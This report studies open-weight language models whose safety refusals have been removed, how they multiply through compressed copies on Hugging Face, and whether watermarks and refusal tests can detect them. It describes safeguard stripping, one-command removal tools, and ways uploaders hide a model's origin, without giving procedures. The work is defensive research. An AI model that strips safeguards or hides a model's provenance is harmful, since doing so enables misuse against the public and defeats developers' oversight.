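| A service on a website | Watermark or fingerprint on pooled answers, refusal test | Developer for the mark; anyone for the refusal test | The weights, and how the refusals were overcome |
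| Text only | Watermark | Developer, or anyone with the detector | The state of the safeguards, and who ran the model |
| Nothing (private use) | None | Nobody | That the altered model exists |

The hosting platform already has the weights, so it is well placed to run the tests that need no key. It could also test behaviour automatically. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether image applications on Hugging Face will produce fake nude pictures of people. A similar program could send harmful requests to language models, at least those that already run on the site.

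### What is in circulation

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, using 55 keywords and checking everything uploaded by 15 prolific producers. It used GPT-5 to filter the 17,727 candidates, which removed about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories (each holding a model or dataset) consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. A model counted as uncensored if someone had intentionally removed its safeguards, by training or by direct editing.

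Production of models with their refusals removed rose after November 2025, when an automated tool reduced the work to a single command. People published about 89 original models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Removing refusals had previously required some knowledge of how language models work inside, so this growth probably brought in many people who would not know how to find or remove a watermark.

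10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended uncensored models. Using GPT-5, it classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The others were ambiguous, and the largest group in the whole collection was general chatbots. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. GitHub's rules make the boundary hard to draw because they allow material that people can use for both attacks and security research.

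Lin and colleagues used a different method and a broader definition. They used uploaders' descriptions to link 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets, then trained a neural network to infer from these links which models lacked safeguards. The network identified 11,598 such models. The team tested 84 of them and confirmed that all were uncensored.

This count includes some models that never had safeguards, so it is not a count of stripped models. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was the most downloaded model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads. Another 8,647 were compressed versions of other models, which leaves 2,951. That is fairly close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted later, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the definitions and periods differ. In both studies, most of the files in circulation were copies.

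### Which models need a tripwire

Uploaders openly label many of these models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. A developer can find these by searching the site. The uploader usually names the original model as well, so a watermark would add almost no information.

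10a Labs found its models largely by keyword, so we can't tell from its count how many others lack those keywords. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models whose status they already knew, and it was right only 74% of the time, compared with 99% for their own method. For example, their method could infer one model's status from a page that did not mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

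Identifying a model's origin from its page can fail when the page gives neither a description nor a parent model, so an uploader can hide the origin just by leaving both out. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 777 of its 12,360 repositories, though most of these seem to have been poorly labelled rather than deliberately concealed. The independence test could trace many such models without a planted mark, because their weights are available.

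A planted mark would therefore be most useful when investigators cannot access the weights, as with websites that conceal which model they use and especially text that has become separated from its source.

### How Hugging Face responds

Hugging Face's policy restricts models according to their purpose. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reproduces the relevant clause, which bars content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The clause does not mention removing safeguards. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face may moderate material outside the listed categories, so the company can still act case by case.

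The boundary is unclear in practice. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The stripped version's name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face left up the same uploader's other stripped models, as well as other people's models that were openly marketed for attacks. It did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one. In a statement to Transformer for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company said that its team is always working on identifying forbidden content and that people should report what they find.

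Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face had flagged 1,916 of the models they studied (16.5%) as policy violations, but this figure is poor evidence of how often the platform enforces its rules. They counted models with the "Not For All Audiences" label, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to spare visitors violent and sexual content they did not ask for. A model's owner adds the label or approves someone else's request to add it, and visitors can click past the warning. Many of the labelled models may be erotic role-play models whose makers were following the site's advice.

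When users report a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, restricting who can download it, asking the owner to make it private, or disabling access. A watermark could provide evidence for such a report, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A developer who posted a secret question and the model's answer there would reveal part of the fingerprint.

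An intellectual property complaint might suit the developer better. Under the procedure quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the rights owner sends a takedown notice and, if the uploader files a valid objection, has 14 US business days to take legal action. Proof of descent would be central to such a complaint. But the complaint would work only if copyright protects model weights and the licence forbids what the uploader did. Licences such as Apache 2.0 allow people to remove safeguards.

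### Why copies outlast a takedown

Most people can't run a large model at full size, so volunteers compress popular models and publish the results. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face. Repackaging is a normal part of using open weights, and stripped models benefit from it too.

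10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original uncensored model. Most repackagers take models that other people have uncensored and published, then republish them under their own accounts, so the copies remain when the original page disappears. Some copies also appear on other sites, such as Ollama, which lets people install a model with one command. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

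Three accounts produced 52% of the copies that 10a Labs counted. One of them, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that copies of those models persist elsewhere, but does not say how many. This concentration suggests that acting against a few repackagers would have more effect than pursuing a thousand producers. Acting against the repackagers would also affect many innocent users, because uncensored models made up only 6% of the output of one of the three accounts.

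Other kinds of files have also remained available after one platform removed them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled five models containing hidden malware, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image models that users uploaded to Hugging Face after the platform Civitai deleted them.

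A checksum can't match a compressed copy to its source, and a robust watermark would also appear in every harmless derivative. To find copies of one particular stripped model, the platform would have to compare other files with that model's weights. A compressed copy should be much closer to those weights than most independently made derivatives are. On a site with millions of models, the platform could use the developer's watermark to narrow the search before comparing weights.

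### A surviving mark proves descent

A watermark found in a chatbot shows only that the chatbot's model descends from the developer's, no matter how low the watermark's false alarm rate is. The refusal test checks whether the safeguards are gone.

To validate such a test, Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models and counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the censored ones 23%. A single reply, whether a harmful answer or a refusal, therefore proves little about whether a model's safeguards have been removed.

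The two groups are easier to separate with all 55 requests. A model with a 23% chance of answering each request will answer about 13 of them, with a standard deviation of about 3, while a model with a 69% chance will answer about 38. In practice the separation is less clear, because models vary and similar requests tend to succeed or fail together. The choice of subjects also matters, because the uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content.

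Counting refusal phrases also scores nonsense as compliance, so Lin and colleagues had two language models grade how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged slightly over 4, and the censored ones slightly under 2. A developer would want both measurements because a badly damaged model may refuse nothing yet be useless to a criminal.

The result also depends on which model the developer uses for comparison. The table gives the share of harmful requests that models answered before and after each kind of change.

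| Change | Immediate parent | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 21% | 78% |
| Direct editing to remove refusals | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Compression and merging appear almost harmless here because most of the parent models had already lost their safeguards or never had any. A developer who compared a suspect model with its immediate parent could conclude that no safeguards had been lost. The right comparison is with the developer's own release, and proof of descent shows which release to use.

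Even a positive watermark test followed by a failed refusal test doesn't show who removed the safeguards. Only 24% of the producers in 10a Labs' data also repackaged models, and the people who build applications are often a third group. The company behind a chatbot may have installed a stripped model with one command, without altering any weights itself. It may also have done so openly. 10a Labs describes a commercial service, Venice.ai, that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it. The maker of a popular stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". To judge whether a particular service is doing harm, the developer would have to investigate separately what it offers its customers.

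### When most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do. The base rate is the share of all cases that are genuine, and people tend to ignore it when they interpret a positive result.

Axelsson gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

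For stripped models, let π be the share of derivatives that have lost their safeguards, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The probability that a flagged model is really stripped is

P(stripped | flag) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Egler and colleagues tested an AI auditing agent on fine-tuned models and measured a detection rate of 56.2% at a false alarm rate of 1%, which are realistic values for an example. Suppose a developer uses an agent with these rates to check 10,000 derivatives, 2% of which are stripped. The agent would flag about 112 of the 200 stripped models and 98 of the 9,800 others, so slightly more than half of its flags would be right. With the same error rates, if only 0.2% were stripped, it would flag about 11 of the 20 stripped models and 100 of the others, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

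| Stripped derivatives among 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 112 | 98 | 53% |
| 100 (1%) | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 11 | 100 | 10% |

The middle row may be the most accurate for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. 10a Labs' percentages imply that roughly 1,200 of the repositories it found derive from Gemma, and Google counts more than 100,000 Gemma variants, which gives a base rate of about 1%. However, the two counts may not cover the same kinds of files, and 10a Labs' count leaves out stripped models that aren't labelled as stripped.

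A sensible developer would begin with a keyword search, which takes almost no effort and removes the models openly labelled as fine-tunes of its own. Fine-tunes would be rarer among the remaining models, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, even though these are the models for which a tripwire would be most useful.

The watermark can't improve these odds, because all 10,000 derivatives should carry it. The odds are worse without the fine-tuning data, which is usually private. With only a standard set of harmful requests, the agent's detection rate was 19.4%, which at a 2% base rate means 39 true flags and 98 false ones.

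Suppose 0.2% of derivatives are stripped and the developer wants 90% of flags to be correct. With a detection rate of 56.2%, the false alarm rate could be at most about 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Even with no false alarms, the developer would need to test about 24,000 harmless models to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Egler and colleagues ran 100 harmless audits for each set of tools.

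The base rate also depends on what the developer is looking for. If the alarm is meant to find only people who deliberately removed safeguards, models whose safeguards weakened during harmless fine-tuning don't count as true cases, so the base rate is lower.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response. If each flag led to an hour of expert review, the 210 flags in the first row would take one person about five weeks, and the developer would find 112 stripped models that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. If each flag led to an automatic takedown, 98 innocent people would lose their work. Review would take far longer across all of Hugging Face, which Faisal reports had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. A 1% false alarm rate there would produce about 33,000 false flags, or about 16 years of work for one reviewer.

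### What imperfect evidence is good for

Casper and colleagues accept that these tools are unreliable but argue for developing them anyway. They write that each safeguard for open-weight models is imperfect but either reduces harm or adds information, and that several together can substantially improve risk management. They say provenance tools are mainly for studying how models spread and how people modify and use them, and they also mention licence enforcement.

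The argument is strongest for research, because a researcher who wants to know how common stripped models are does not need every flag to be right. If a share *s* of the tested models raises a flag, the true share of stripped models is approximately

π = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the first row, 210 flags among 10,000 models give *s* = 2.1%, and the formula recovers the true 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The researcher can estimate how many models are stripped without knowing which ones. A regulator could use this to see whether the share was rising, and a developer could use it to see whether new safeguards had made a difference.

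This works only if the researcher knows the false alarm rate accurately. If the rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the same 210 flags would imply that only 1.1% of the models were stripped. When the true share of stripped models is 0.2%, the margin of error is larger than the share, so 10,000 models are too few to show that any were stripped.

Enforcement needs a correct answer in each individual case, but sometimes a licensor only has to prove that a model is derived from its own. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored open-weight models behind 52 web applications. The licences of 25 of these models forbade commercial use, and 25 of the applications were using such models commercially. The licensors of those models do not have to show that anyone removed a safeguard. A watermark or fingerprint with a very low false alarm rate could be persuasive evidence of a model's origin, especially against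 a host who has renamed it.

A flag can also be a reason to investigate further. Security staff treat a honeytoken alert this way when they ask the employee who triggered it for an explanation. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer ways to follow up, because it usually can't identify the person behind an account or inspect a host's computers. Casper and colleagues add that current methods for tracing a model's descent work poorly on merged models, which have several parents, and when people deliberately disguise a model's origin. They want anyone using the results to account for both kinds of error.

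All of this assumes that somebody runs the tests. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Some developers may mark their models and have a reason not to say so. But Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. A developer would bear the whole cost of a watermark and a team to look for it, while much of the benefit would go to the public.
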